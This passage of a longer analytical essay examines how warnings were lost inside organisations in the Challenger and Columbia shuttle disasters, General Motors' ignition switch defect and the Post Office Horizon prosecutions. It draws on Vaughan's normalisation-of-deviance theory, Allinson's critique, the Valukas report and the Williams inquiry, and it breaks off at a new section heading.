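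The terms used to describe ring erosion changed as well. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When the second shuttle flight came back in November 1981 with an eroded ring, nobody mentioned it at the next readiness review. By March 1984, Thiokol had calculated that the gas could eat away no more than 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. Managers began calling erosion "acceptable" that month, and by September the term was "allowable".

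Then, on a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and the backup ring behind it was also damaged. In July, Mulloy told the Level I conference that the problem was "closed", because engineers would test the joints for leaks at a higher pressure. Yet engineers at Marshall and Thiokol had suspected since 1984 that high-pressure leak tests blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings.

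The same month, a formal launch constraint came into force because of the damage. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Moore nor Aldrich knew that it existed. That autumn, Mulloy was describing new damage as "within experience base". At the Level I review for *Challenger*, on 15 January 1986, he reported no anomalies on the previous mission, which had launched only three days earlier and whose boosters turned out to have damage in three joints.

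On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that the company risked losing a flight unless it assigned a team to the joint. The memo, which the Online Ethics Center has published, also went to several other Thiokol managers. On 19 August the company gave NASA headquarters some of the joint's history in a briefing with 55 charts. Thiokol asked for a better joint but advised that it was safe to keep flying. The briefing bypassed Aldrich, who told the Rogers Commission that this was a critical breakdown in the process.

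### The night before the launch

A Marshall manager was the first to raise the cold, asking a Thiokol colleague at about one in the afternoon on 27 January whether the forecast worried the company. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met and decided that it did, and at 5.45 p.m. they held a first conference call with Marshall. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, heard them recommend a delay. He proposed that Marshall's director join the next call and telephoned his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to suggest alerting Aldrich. Reinartz had understood only that some questions needed looking into, and he did not tell Aldrich.

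The main call began at 8.45 p.m. and linked Utah, Marshall and the launch site at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. After his engineers went through their charts, Lund gave their conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that he had inspected the hardware from both flights, and that the soot from the cold one was blacker and covered much more of the joint. When the others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back.

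George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful launches without it, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, at first supported his engineers, then asked for five minutes off the call.

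The break lasted half an hour. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without polling the engineers. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as the worst case so far and still seal, and that the backup ring was in position if it failed to seal. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

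Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing with the NASA managers there. He understood why they questioned the 53°F limit, but as he understood it, the booster was qualified only down to 40°F, and he could not see how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below that. He said he would not want to explain it to a board of inquiry.

Shortly afterwards, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They told him that high seas had driven off the ships that collected the used boosters, so NASA might lose some parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that the written launch criteria covered weather in the recovery area but not the temperature of the joints. He considered the seals a Level III matter that had been resolved at that level. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the Kennedy centre all testified that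 they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who decided to launch Challenger would have done so if they had known all the facts. Thomas said flatly that he would not have. But he said this after seven people had died, and William Lucas, Marshall's director, let the launch go ahead despite knowing some of the facts. Lucas admitted that at about five that morning he had learned of the initial recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Kilminster's signed fax reversing it had reassured him. A call to Aldrich would probably have saved the crew only if Aldrich had also heard that almost all the engineers still objected, and not even Mulloy and Hardy knew that.

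### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules. She had expected to find that they had broken them to keep to a schedule.

She named the first part the *normalisation of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of a danger sign as normal because earlier occurrences did no harm. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more, until flying with damaged rings was routine. Each decision rested on a technical argument and became a precedent for the next. NASA's engineers measured this danger sign to a thousandth of an inch, unlike most of the signs in Turner's incubation period, which people overlook or misread.

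Feynman thought the technical argument was wrong from the beginning. NASA claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had burned only a third of the way to the point of failure. He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The designers did not mean the beam to crack, so the bridge has no safety factor.

The second part, the *culture of production*, is the set of assumptions that made these decisions look like ordinary work. Engineers expected one another to argue from measurements. NASA's bureaucracy expected people to follow procedures and report through the proper channels. Congress and the White House had also promoted and funded the shuttle as a vehicle that would fly often and cheaply. Because people shared these assumptions, nobody had to order an engineer to take a risk. Boisjoly himself told the Rogers Commission that management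 had the right to make the decision after hearing from an engineer.

The third part is structural secrecy. Vaughan traced it to several features of NASA's structure, and each appears in the events before the launch.

Specialisation meant that few people outside the seal group could judge its work, so the higher boards depended on its conclusions. It also meant that information travelled by separate routes. The joint Thiokol and Marshall team testing the seals did not report to Level II, and Marshall arranged the money for new booster casings directly with headquarters. Aldrich said if the budget had gone through his office, he would have realised something was going on.

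Senior officials also had to consider the whole shuttle, so their subordinates gave them summaries. The charts from February 1985 show how quickly these summaries lost detail. Doubts tend to be left out first, because a short briefing has to include a conclusion but has little room for the arguments against it.

Officials far from the hardware looked for formal signals, such as an anomaly report or a violation of the launch criteria. After the accident, Aldrich found that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it had sent his office no anomaly reports about the erosion. This also explains why Aldrich heard about the parachutes but not the seals in the late telephone call.

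Finally, safety staff depended on the people whose work they checked. At Marshall, the safety and quality office reported to the director of science and engineering, who was responsible for developing the hardware. The Rogers Commission called this the "silent safety program" and noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

This can happen without anyone hiding anything, and Vaughan rejected the charge that managers had deliberately suppressed the O-ring problem. Mulloy briefed Level I on erosion several times in 1984 and 1985, which partly supports her. But the Rogers Commission found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves and try to solve them internally. Reinartz agreed under questioning that he had personally decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

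### Columbia

Vaughan ended her book by predicting another accident, because she thought NASA was reproducing the conditions that had led to the first. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas while returning from a 16-day mission, killing all seven crew members. According to Vaughan, the manager who had run the booster project in 1986 sent her an e-mail headed "Déjà Vu All Over Again!"

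Her explanation seemed to fit so well that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recruited her. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents in the first volume of the board's *Report* (2003), so the board's endorsement of her theory is not independent confirmation. The board's reconstruction of the flight is better evidence, because it rests on e-mails, recordings and interviews that anyone can compare with the theory.

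On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit *Columbia*'s left wing at about 500 miles per hour. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, although the design did not allow for it, and NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank had hit a booster. Managers chose not to class this as an in-flight anomaly and let two more missions, including *Columbia*'s, go ahead before an explanation was due.

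Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The chairman of the group that studied launch film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, whether the Defense Department could photograph the wing in orbit. On 21 January a team of engineers assessing the damage decided it needed pictures too. Its co-chairman, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed the manager of Johnson's shuttle engineering office to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. A manager at another contractor made a separate request by telephone that day.

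On 22 January Hale called a Defense Department representative, who began looking into what was available. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, heard about this and tried to find out who had a "requirement" for pictures, but the people she asked knew of none. She did not ask Rocha's team, whose request had gone through the engineering department rather than the mission's chain of command. She then had the inquiry stopped. A NASA liaison officer wrote to thank the Defense Department and said the one problem the episode had revealed was the need to send such requests through official channels.

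Rocha drafted an e-mail in which he called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

His team had to estimate the damage with a computer model that engineers had calibrated on much smaller debris. The foam had about 640 times the volume of the test pieces. The model predicted a hole deeper than the tiles that protected the wing, but the engineers discounted the result because they knew the model usually overestimated damage. A manager's summary of their work for Ham's team on 24 January left out most of this uncertainty. Ham's team concluded that the strike did not endanger the flight.

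The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found much of 1986 repeated:

- Managers had taken years of survivable damage as evidence of safety.
- They were working to a tight schedule, in this case for the International Space Station.
- Safety staff heard about the requests for pictures and did not press them.
- Engineers again had to prove that something was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

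The board wanted an independent technical authority, free of schedule pressure, to make such judgements.

The engineers in 2003 were in a worse position than Boisjoly in one way. He had been asked for data he did not have, but Rocha's team was asking for the pictures that would provide the data, and could not show that it needed them without already having them. The managers were also further from the dispute, since Ham stopped the inquiry without knowing who had made the request, whereas Mulloy had heard Thiokol's engineers make their case.

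Ham had also told her team that little could be done about a damaged wing during the flight. NASA later studied the question for the board and judged a rescue feasible, though almost everything would have had to go right. If managers had asked for pictures on the second day and confirmed the damage soon afterwards, ground crews might have got the shuttle *Atlantis* ready in time to rescue the crew.

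### Allinson's objection

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of Vaughan's book, the philosopher Robert Allinson (1998) argued that she had explained away the responsibility for the launch. He objected to her calling it a "mistake" that people made while following rules. She had written that their culture made it unlikely that they could have decided otherwise, and he replied that this view turned responsible professionals into parts of a machine. He also thought her own evidence contradicted her account. She had documented senior officials cutting safety staff and testing, and he did not see how anyone could call the result routine.

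Allinson had a better argument about the night before the Challenger launch. The managers had heard the engineers who knew the seal best advise against launching, but chose to carry on and not to tell their superiors. Vaughan maintained that the rules did not require them to report the advice. Allinson answered that when lives are at stake, people sometimes have to do more than the rules require. No one told the crew either, so they could not accept the risk.

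Vaughan and Allinson also disagreed about the burden of proof. Vaughan thought it shifted to Thiokol that evening because Thiokol was changing its position, having certified the booster as ready less than three weeks earlier. Allinson replied that the burden always falls on whoever wants to launch, because nobody can prove that a flight is certain to fail, and engineers who have to prove it will always lose. Allinson seems right about where the burden belonged. Lund told the Rogers Commission that he should have noticed the roles switching, and Vaughan's account helps to explain why he didn't.

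Vaughan's chapter for the Columbia board contains an answer to this kind of criticism, though it does not mention Allinson. She wrote that individuals must always take responsibility for their actions, but that NASA could not solve its problems just by moving or replacing them. *Columbia* gave her good reason to think so, because by 2003 different people held the jobs and they made similar decisions. This is a strong argument against relying on dismissals, but it doesn't settle Allinson's point, because two groups in the same situation can both choose badly.

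Lovingood's conduct suggests that someone at Marshall could have acted differently. He worked under the same rules as Reinartz and was on the same first call, and he thought that Aldrich should be warned. But the managers spent the evening arguing about the seals, and Hardy had said in front of everyone that he would not overrule the contractor, so Allinson is wrong to claim that they "casually" risked lives. Thiokol's managers could have stopped the launch simply by repeating their initial recommendation against it.

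### What counted as evidence

On the night before the launch, the managers at Marshall had the warning and the reasons for it, but they did not think the reasons were good enough. Boisjoly's strongest evidence was the colour and extent of soot, and the flight at 75°F seemed to contradict him.

NASA's own records held better evidence. The Rogers Commission pointed out that the managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, and these ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. Inspectors had examined the boosters from 23 missions. According to the temperatures the commission published, all four launches below 65°F had heat damage or leaking gas in the joints between cases, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among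 the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

This comparison has weaknesses. Its dividing line was chosen after the event, and Thiokol may not yet have had the results from one of the cold flights, which had taken off only on 12 January. All four cold flights also came after the increase in leak-test pressure, which probably caused some of the damage. But among the 15 flights after that change, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the other 11.

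Nobody on the call presented this comparison, including the engineers who opposed the launch, though they had the numbers for most of it. They could not have used it to predict exactly what would happen with *Challenger*'s joint at an estimated 31°F, because no shuttle had flown anywhere near that cold. They could at least have used it to answer the objection about the flight at 75°F.

Mulloy's evidence for launching was not much better than Boisjoly's against it. He relied partly on two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F. When the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Rogers Commission, asked whether the ring had been in an actual joint, he said it had not. At an ordinary readiness review, Thiokol would have had to show that the joint worked at the forecast temperature, and Boisjoly's lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

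## The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM), the largest American carmaker, began recalling small cars with a weak ignition switch. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million vehicles, mostly Chevrolet Cobalts and similar models from 2003 to 2007. A knee or a heavy key ring could turn the switch from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbags also shut down, so they did not inflate in a crash.

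NASA's managers had at least classed the O-ring joint as something that could destroy a shuttle. GM's engineers knew about the stalls from the start of production but treated them as an inconvenience to customers. For years, the people investigating the stalls did not realise that the airbags were involved.

The fullest account is Anton Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). In March 2014, GM asked Valukas, a former federal prosecutor and the chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team held more than 350 interviews with over 230 people and reviewed more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. He finished the report by the end of May.

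### Who knew what

Valukas summarised his findings for a Senate subcommittee that July, in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014). His summary and the evidence from congressional inquiries show how five groups divided the facts:

| Group | What its members knew | What they missed or left undone |
|---|---|---|
| The switch engineer | That the switch fell short of GM's specification in 2002, and that a stronger one replaced it in 2006 | Did not tell management in 2002; later denied that the switch had changed |
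| Engineers investigating stalls, 2004–05 | That the switch turned too easily and could stall a moving car | Did not know that this disabled the airbags |
| Engineers investigating airbags, from 2007 | That airbags were failing to inflate in Cobalts; from 2009, that the ignition's position mattered | Did not make the link to the stalls for years; did not know that the switch had changed |
| GM's lawyers | The facts of individual crashes; by 2011, that GM might have to pay punitive damages | Did not take the matter to the general counsel |
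| Outside crash investigators | By 2007, that the switch and the airbag failures were connected | Could not order a recall |

GM's employees had all the facts between them, but courts disagree about whether a company knows what its employees separately know (the question of *collective knowledge*).

GM wanted a new ignition switch that would be cheaper, more reliable and less likely to catch fire. The switch worked badly in prototype cars, and the engineer in charge, Ray DeGiorgio, had to redesign its electrical system (MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014). It also took less force to turn than GM's specification required. DeGiorgio feared that more changes would upset the electrical system again, and he wrongly believed that the low turning force would not matter, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2014). He approved the switch in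 2002. GM did not require anyone else to review this decision, and the people who later investigated the Cobalt did not learn of it until 2013.

GM had already come across the ignition problem in 2001, on a pre-production Saturn Ion, and again on a pre-production Cobalt, according to its engineering documents analysed in The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014).

### Stalling as a matter of convenience

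By 2004 customers were complaining that their cars stalled while moving, and GM engineers had switched off the ignition with their knees on test drives. A product safety team tried to reproduce the stalls by driving around a company parking lot, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

In February 2005 GM sent its dealers a notice saying that cars could stall because the ignition switch had low torque, meaning it offered little resistance to turning. It told dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings, but GM did not send the notice to owners.

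The engineers then took possible remedies to two committees that considered changes to cars in production. One of them, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, was supposed to prevent the kind of oversight that followed. Valukas explains that it included engineers from across the vehicle's systems so that somebody would notice if a fault in one part affected another. On 1 March 2005 this committee was shown two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. Michigan Public (2014) reported that GM rejected one repair in 2005 because it would take too long and cost too much, and later dropped another.

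The committees weighed the cost because they did not think they were dealing with a safety defect. GM employees consistently told Valukas that cost should not affect the decision once they had identified a safety problem, according to page-numbered extracts of his report in *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. For a fault that only annoyed customers, engineers had to show that a repair was worth the money. GM's budget rules made that harder, because a team that wanted a change affecting other models also became responsible for the cost on those models. The company was losing billions of dollars, and in the autumn of 2005 it announced that it would close nine factories and cut 30,000 jobs.

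The classification was also difficult to correct, because people dealing with a matter of convenience had little reason to ask about airbags. The fact most likely to change their minds was that a stall disabled the airbags. The engineers on the review committee were supposed to notice such connections, but they discussed the stalls and missed this one. In June 2005 GM publicly assured consumers that the switch posed no safety problem.

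Ignorance about the airbags explains only part of this mistake, because a driver who suddenly loses the engine and power steering on a motorway is in danger even if the airbags work. The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, points out in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) that carmakers had issued more than 300 safety recalls for stalling. GM had also lost a case in 1976 in which a federal judge treated a loss of engine power on the road as a safety hazard. In a letter to Valukas two weeks later, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) accused him of leaving out material showing that GM's most senior managers considered stalling a safety defect. The engineers could therefore have classified the fault correctly from what was already known about cars.

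Classification also made the defect harder to find in the accident data. Carmakers must report claims of death and injury to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and give a code for the component involved, but the ignition switch had no code. GM entered "Unknown" for a fatal crash in Wisconsin in 2006. It entered "Engine and Engine Cooling" for a 2004 case in which a Saturn Ion stalled and floodwater swept a mother and her daughter off the road. The Center for Auto Safety criticised Valukas for ignoring 2,004 death and injury reports. That total covers every claim on the recalled models, so it is a poor measure of how many people the switch harmed. But because of the coding, anyone who searched the data by component would have found the relevant cases scattered under several headings.

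### A new switch with the old number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch that was harder to turn. He kept the same part number, and GM did nothing about the cars already on the road.

Engineers, mechanics and investigators use part numbers to tell which parts are identical. The switch's part number had not changed, so people at GM believed that every Cobalt had the same switch. When they later compared model years, they found many more cases of airbags failing to inflate in cars made before the 2008 model year. If an unchanged switch were to blame, newer cars should have had the same trouble. The difference between model years should have led them to suspect the switch, but it seemed to be evidence against that explanation, much as the damaged O-rings from a flight at 75°F had seemed to be evidence against the danger of cold.

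In 2007, GM assigned an engineer to study the airbag failures but did not tell him what to produce or by when. That year, a Wisconsin state trooper and a crash research team at Indiana University had already connected the failure of a Cobalt's airbags to inflate in the October 2006 crash with the ignition switch. Both had examined the ignition and the airbags together in a single wreck, whereas at GM different people handled stalls and airbags.

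NHTSA had paid for one of those studies and still did not follow it up. House committee investigators found that the agency had enough information to identify a possible defect as early as 2007, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014). The regulator therefore overlooked the same connection as the manufacturer, even though it had no financial interest in selling the cars.

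In 2009 GM's engineers realised that the airbags depended on the position of the ignition. They had already begun to ask DeGiorgio whether the switch had changed, and he said that it had not. Fortune (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that DeGiorgio's "deliberate decision to not change the part number" had misled investigators for years. DeGiorgio testified that he did not remember approving the new switch or deciding to keep the part number. GM had made the investigation depend on the answers of the man whose work was in question, although its engineers could have checked by taking apart an old switch and a new one.

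Brooke Melton died in her Cobalt in 2010, and her parents sued. Their expert compared switches from different years and saw that the parts inside were different. GM learned of this in April 2013. Tim Murphy, the congressman who chaired the House hearings, complained that GM had failed to make this comparison in more than seven years of investigation (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

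The discovery also raised the estimated risk for each older car. If only those cars had the weak switch, the known crashes had all come from fewer vehicles than GM had thought.

### The lawsuits and the December meeting

GM's lawyers had different information about the problem, because families sued over particular crashes and the legal department received the evidence in each case. By 2011 employees knew of a pattern of airbag failures in Cobalts and knew that the switch might be the cause. An outside law firm warned that a jury might award punitive damages because GM had failed to deal with the problem for so long.

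GM's in-house lawyers did not pass this warning to the general counsel, Michael Millikin, who could have raised it with other senior executives. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) notes that Valukas therefore cleared him. GM dismissed 15 employees after the report, including a senior lawyer responsible for product liability cases.

The recall proposal reached the Executive Field Action Decision Committee, which had the power to approve it, on 17 December 2013, eight months after GM learned that the switch had changed. Nobody told the committee that people had died. NHTSA (2014) found that one GM participant asked what the rush was, and the committee did not agree to a recall. It approved one when it met again on 31 January 2014, but the recall left out some of the affected cars because staff had again failed to gather all the relevant information.

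The committee had been given a technical proposal and asked to decide whether to recall cars. Its members would have understood how urgent the decision was if they had known about the deaths. Unlike the shuttle managers who had never heard of Thiokol's objections, these executives knew about the fault and could have asked whether it had hurt anyone.

### The salute and the nod

Valukas complained that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" but that he could not identify anyone who had made a decision. GM employees had names for two of the habits that led to this.

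One witness described the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that a problem belonged to somebody else. GM Authority (2014), a news site that covers the company, reproduces the passage. Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, told investigators about the "GM nod". Everyone in a meeting would nod in agreement with a plan, then leave with no intention of carrying it out.

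The nod is harder to detect than the salute. An engineer who gets the salute knows that he has not found anyone to help, but after the nod he may believe that his warning has led to a decision, so he has less reason to take it to anyone else. In a company with many committees, an issue can pass from one to another for years this way. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Valukas as writing that although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, "nobody took responsibility".

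The evidence that these habits were common is thin, since it comes mainly from two memorable descriptions. Valukas thought it difficult to say whether GM's general culture was to blame. The evidence about GM's record-keeping is better. In 2008 GM trained some employees to avoid certain words in writing, including, according to NHTSA, "defect" and "dangerous". Several employees told Valukas that they took no notes in important safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want any, a belief he called an urban myth. But many meetings had no clear record of who attended or what they decided, which made it easy for people to deny afterwards that a decision had been theirs.

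### An inquiry that GM paid for

The obvious objection to Valukas's account is that GM had good reason to prefer it. If the inquiry found that the engineers were muddled and the executives uninformed, the company could dismiss the engineers and keep the executives. His report reached roughly that conclusion. It cleared Barra and Millikin and found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. Valukas was also not independent of GM, since his firm was its outside counsel and GM's 2015 settlement with prosecutors lists him among the company's attorneys.

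The Center for Auto Safety called the report "an elaborate whitewash". The Center's most specific complaint was that Valukas confirmed that two designs for the switch had existed, but did not interview anyone or cite any documents about who had chosen the weaker one. A supplier had designed both versions for GM in 2001, one with a longer plunger that held the key more firmly. GM used the weaker version and changed to the longer plunger in 2006.

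At the House hearing, Representative Diana DeGette argued that ignorance did not excuse GM's senior leaders, because they were responsible for the systems that should have alerted them to the defect. She did not claim that Barra had known about it. Barra had run global product development from 2011, and the staff responsible for vehicle safety reported to her, directly or through others. At least one senior executive who worked on the switch problem reported to her directly. Most of the safety reports the board received contained only aggregate figures, and no single committee of directors was responsible for vehicle safety. Ignorance helped GM's leaders once the lawsuits began, but it would count as strategic ignorance only if they had arranged it for that purpose.

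There are also reasons to believe Valukas. His team copied top executives' hard drives and checked what witnesses said against documents and other witnesses. He reported the warning about punitive damages, which was useful to people suing GM. NHTSA's failure also makes it easier to believe that GM was muddled, because the agency had no recall costs to avoid and still did not connect the switch with the airbags. Valukas told the Senate that he was leaving the credibility of witnesses, and any civil or criminal guilt, for others to judge.

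The number of deaths was also disputed. GM first linked the switch to 13 deaths, counting only frontal crashes in which the airbags had not inflated and leaving out other crashes that a stall might have caused. By September 2015 it had acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports that the compensation fund GM had set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. The fund was deciding whom to compensate, so its total may include some crashes that the switch did not cause, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

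### The settlement

In September 2015 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged GM with wire fraud and with scheming to conceal the defect from its regulator. GM agreed to forfeit $900 million, and the prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if it kept to the terms. In the agreement, which is attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a potentially lethal defect and had misled consumers about the safety of its cars.

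Valukas had described people with no sense of urgency, but the prosecutors gave a different explanation for the last two years of delay. The charges state that by the spring of 2012 GM's staff knew the switch could disable the airbags. They took the matter "offline", outside the normal recall process, because they feared damage to the business and wanted answers ready for every question from the regulator, the press and customers. In presentations to NHTSA in October 2012 and November 2013, GM praised its own recall process.

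The prosecutors' account is not wholly independent of Valukas's, because they relied partly on facts from GM's internal inquiry and praised the company for supplying them. But their account is harsher, and GM, which had good legal advice, agreed to admissions that support it. Confusion convincingly explains what happened up to about 2011, when the engineers do seem to have been unable to fit the evidence together, but it is a much less convincing explanation from the spring of 2012. In *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, Marianne Jennings and Lawrence Trautman go further and call the whole decade "an elaborate cover-up", but that description poorly fits the years when the engineers were honestly baffled by the part number.

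Taking the matter offline may also have kept GM's own decision-makers uninformed, because they were supposed to learn of dangerous faults through the normal recall process.

The prosecutors charged no individual employees, according to JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015). Preet Bharara, who led the office, told reporters that prosecutors had to apply the laws as they found them, Courthouse News reported. The lack of charges means that his office did not think it could convict anyone, but it does not show that nobody had done wrong.

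GM's bankruptcy complicated responsibility further. In July 2009 a new company bought the old one's assets and took over its name. The charges covered only the new company's conduct, from 2012 onwards. A footnote to the agreement states that the new GM did not accept responsibility for what the old one had done or known, although the old one had approved the switch, called it safe and replaced it without a recall.

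### What GM changed

GM appointed a vice-president for global vehicle safety, added 35 product safety investigators and began a Speak Up for Safety programme to encourage employees to report dangers. It also moved recall decisions to the highest levels of the company, according to its own list of changes. Valukas had made 90 recommendations, including that employees certify every year that they had reported all their safety concerns and that GM survey them after a year.

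These measures address some of the failures better than others. More investigators should reduce delays, and a reporting programme gives engineers somewhere to take a concern that a committee has acknowledged but not acted on. But the programme depends on engineers recognising a danger, and those who investigated the stalls in 2005 did not think stalling was a safety problem.

GM's own conduct does not clearly show how much the changes achieved. By mid-June 2014 the company had announced 39 recalls since January, including one for other models in which a heavy key ring could turn off the ignition. The number might mean that GM had become better at finding defects, or only that it was clearing a backlog while Congress was watching. In May 2014 NHTSA fined GM $35 million for reporting the ignition switch defect late, and put it under close supervision. A year later the agency's head, Mark Rosekind,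 said that GM was "in a better place" and extended the supervision for another year. In 2019 GM's leaders were still insisting that the old culture had gone. Rosekind's judgement carries more weight than theirs, but neither statement measures how much GM had changed.

The 2015 settlement required GM to pay for an independent monitor, who would have access to its records and staff for three years. One of his tasks was to assess how well GM passed allegations and engineering analyses from lawsuits to the people who decided on recalls, which its lawyers had failed to do with the ignition switch. He had to report at least every four months, but only to GM and the prosecutors. The agreement also required him to keep GM's non-public information confidential and to return or destroy it within thirty days of finishing.

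## The Post Office and its Horizon computer system

For more than a decade, the Post Office's lawyers prosecuted people who ran British post offices, relying on accounts from a computer system, Horizon, that sometimes showed losses that had never happened. They were bringing the cases, whereas GM's lawyers learned about the ignition switch because families sued the company. The government owned the Post Office, but a contractor, Fujitsu, built and ran Horizon, so the people who knew most about its faults worked for a different organisation from the people who needed to know about them.

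### From a shortfall to a conviction

Subpostmasters run most British post offices as independent businesses under contract. Horizon reached their branches between about September 1999 and early 2002. It recorded each sale and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have at the end of an accounting period. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office usually treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt.

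A software fault could produce a discrepancy in a branch's accounts when no money was missing. At the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk in 2005, Horizon counted transfers between the branch's tills twice. Subpostmasters had little chance of proving such faults, as Mr Justice Fraser explained in his December 2019 judgment on Horizon's reliability, which is among the documents of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026). He was ruling in a High Court case brought against the Post Office by about 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates. The record of a lottery ticket sale went from a terminal in the shop to the lottery operator, then through another system, before it reached the branch's accounts. Subpostmasters could not see the audit data, and the Post Office had decided not to give them a button for disputing a figure. A subpostmaster who disagreed had to accept the figure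 first and then ring a helpline. Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect for the Post Office, testified that the Post Office wanted data to flow quickly because that kept its books tidy.

A subpostmaster who could not pay a shortfall might sign the accounts as though the money was there, to keep the branch open. That was false accounting, a crime, and in England and Wales the Post Office could prosecute it without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. It often charged theft as well. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), has little doubt that defence lawyers advised many people to admit false accounting, since a conviction for theft would probably mean prison. A guilty plea also meant there was no trial at which anyone might examine Horizon. Jo Hamilton, a Hampshire subpostmaster, pleaded guilty to false accounting over about £36,000, although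 the Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of theft. Those who fought their cases faced a legal presumption that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and Fujitsu and the Post Office had that evidence.

Williams published Volume 1 of his report in July 2025. He estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on evidence that included Horizon data, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office suspended thousands of subpostmasters. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when he wrote. By 30 September 2026 the Horizon schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The families of 13 people who killed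 themselves blame Horizon. Williams lacked the medical evidence to confirm the link but considers it a real possibility. At least 59 others told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

Volume 1 gives brief conclusions about who knew that Horizon could show false losses, but not the evidence for them. Some Fujitsu employees discovered the problem before the roll-out. Williams is satisfied that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about it in Horizon Online, the version that replaced the original in 2010. He is more guarded about the original version, writing that senior and junior Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known", which covers both people who hid the problem and people who never asked about it.

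Sir Wyn Williams has promised the evidence in later volumes. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), dated 8 July, he wrote that the other five volumes would be published together and were still some months away, because the people he criticises have a right to respond first. Until then, the best sources on individuals are court judgments, company documents and testimony, though some of the testimony conflicts.

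### The contract as a partition

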